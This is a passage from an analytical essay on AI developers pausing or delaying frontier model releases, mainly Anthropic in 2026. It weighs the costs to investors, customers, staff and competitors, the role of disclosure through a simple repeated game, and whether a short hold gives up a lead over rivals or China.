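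The rise does make a severe loss of confidence unlikely, since that would probably have shown despite the index funds' purchases. Those purchases could easily have hidden a modest penalty. To look for one, a researcher could compare Anthropic with other companies that MSCI added on the same day and adjust for general movements in AI shares. The comparison would still measure the reaction to the whole essay, including its call for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors, and investors may have welcomed those laws more than they disliked the delay.

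### Customers, staff and rivals

An earlier hold suggests how customers respond. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May. Withholding its strongest model from the public evidently did not drive customers away, but they might have spent even more if they could have bought it. Anthropic also let some vetted organisations use a preview from April, so the hold was only partial.

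A much smaller example came in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. The company tested the model for almost a week and decided it was less capable than feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that the short delay had no serious consequences, although Amodei called the decision painful because of market pressure. We can infer little from a week's delay about the effects of a pause of several months.

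There is no good evidence on whether the holds of late 2026 drove customers away. Customers can't cancel a model that has never gone on sale, so any loss would appear as slower growth or as new customers choosing Google. Detecting it would take several months of business spending figures.

Caution may help a company recruit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one developer's responsible practices push others to copy them. He says many people have joined Anthropic because of such practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is one way holding can benefit the company that holds, as in the second version of the game, but Amodei gives no figures. thezvi suspects that some candidates mention these practices because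 they want to fit in at Anthropic.

Staff can also leave because a company is moving too fast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and said the industry was gambling with people's lives. His departure is one case, but it suggests that slowing down could help a developer keep worried employees.

The release dates do not show rivals speeding up in response to a hold. Google announced Argon two days after news of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which is too little time to prepare a frontier model. It released Neon twelve days before Amodei's second essay. Google could have read about Anthropic's training delay in the prospectus by then, but a company would be unlikely to rush to release a model in November because a competitor had postponed one that might appear many months later. Google seems to have kept to its own plans, though a rival that does so still gains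 on a developer that holds.

### Delays that rivals did not know about

Anthropic often disclosed its delays late. The public learned about the week of extra tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet some months later. In October, four months after the Mythos hold ended, Amodei described the losses it had caused. Anthropic first disclosed the training delay as a risk factor in a long financial document, five weeks before Amodei presented it to the industry as an example.

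A developer that holds back a release can set an example only if others know about it. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers have to tell each other when a model fails so that the rest can pause. A developer that holds in secret accepts the disadvantages of waiting without giving anyone a reason to reciprocate. A rival that releases in the meantime may not realise that it has passed up a chance to cooperate.

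Repeating the earlier game shows why it matters how quickly developers notice cheating. Suppose two developers play it ten times, and each holds until it notices that the other has released. A developer that cheats from the start gets 4 instead of 3 each round until the other notices, and then 2 instead of 3. If the other notices after two rounds, cheating gains 2 and loses 8. If it notices after six, cheating gains 6 and loses 4. This leaves out the temptation to cheat near the end, when there is little cooperation left to lose. But it shows that even sincere developers will find it hard to sustain a pause if they learn about each other's conduct months late.

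Keeping a pause secret has some practical advantages. Rivals that know a developer cannot release before January can time their own launches accordingly, and an early announcement might reveal a weakness before the developer has fixed it. Both problems would be smaller if the developer told an auditor immediately and the public later. The auditor could confirm when the pause started and ended without publishing the reason for it.

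Outsiders had to trust Anthropic about the training delay, because nobody outside the company had seen the original date and Anthropic would judge for itself when its security was good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

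Anthropic probably did postpone the date, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring lawsuits. It is harder to tell whether the delay slowed anything. Alaga and Schuett advise developers to plan how they would use computers left idle by a pause. This is sensible management, but it also means that a pause in one kind of work can speed up another. Anthropic says it used the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up better protected computing systems. An evaluator with access to staff lists and computing records could confirm this.

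### Whether a pause hands over the lead

Amodei thinks stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not be first to build the most powerful systems. He also argues that the leading company has the most influence over other companies' practices, but admits that its lead speeds up the whole field.

In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on this argument. He supposed that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet for Anthropic.

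The same numbers lead to a different conclusion for a short delay, which may not change who leads. Suppose a six-week hold carries a one-in-ten chance of Anthropic losing the lead. That would lower the overall chance of a good outcome from 80 to 78 per cent. The hold would still be worthwhile if it raised Anthropic's own chance of success by a little over two percentage points. So the argument against stopping altogether doesn't rule out a delay if the developer uses the time well. The weakest part of the calculation is the first assumption, that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, because every developer is inclined to believe this about itself.

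A hold can even protect a lead. Anthropic postponed pretraining partly to guard the new model's weights, and a developer whose weights are stolen loses much of its advantage however fast it has worked. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a related case for slowing all US developers. Chinese companies train on the output of American models, a method known as distillation, and may steal algorithms or weights. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy and slow down too.

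This works only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American models. Freedom Bunker notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on November 4, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is a poor measure of a lead, and copying may explain part of the result. Amodei himself estimates that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

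Six weeks is a short delay given how fast Anthropic is progressing. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 21 months, and Anthropic delayed only one stage of work on one model. The delay Amodei announced in November was also much shorter than the extra year or two that he had said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

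A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be a larger burden, but it would not necessarily change the ranking of US frontier developers, since it would apply to all of them. It would affect their lead over China, particularly if each new generation of models had to wait. Critics also say such rules would favor the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that leading developers can afford the lawyers the rules require and would end up writing the rules themselves. Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar complaint about the September proposal, telling developers to police themselves without a cartel. These objections apply less to a unilateral hold, which places no burden on rivals.

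thezvi believes the American lead is large enough, and the other ways of restraining China good enough, that competition with China is not a strong objection to slowing down. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If Amodei would, his main objection is that others cannot be trusted to stop, and better inspection might overcome it. If he wouldn't, because he thinks the benefits of AI are too great or that Anthropic can build it safely, then no agreement among developers would persuade him to do more than slow down.
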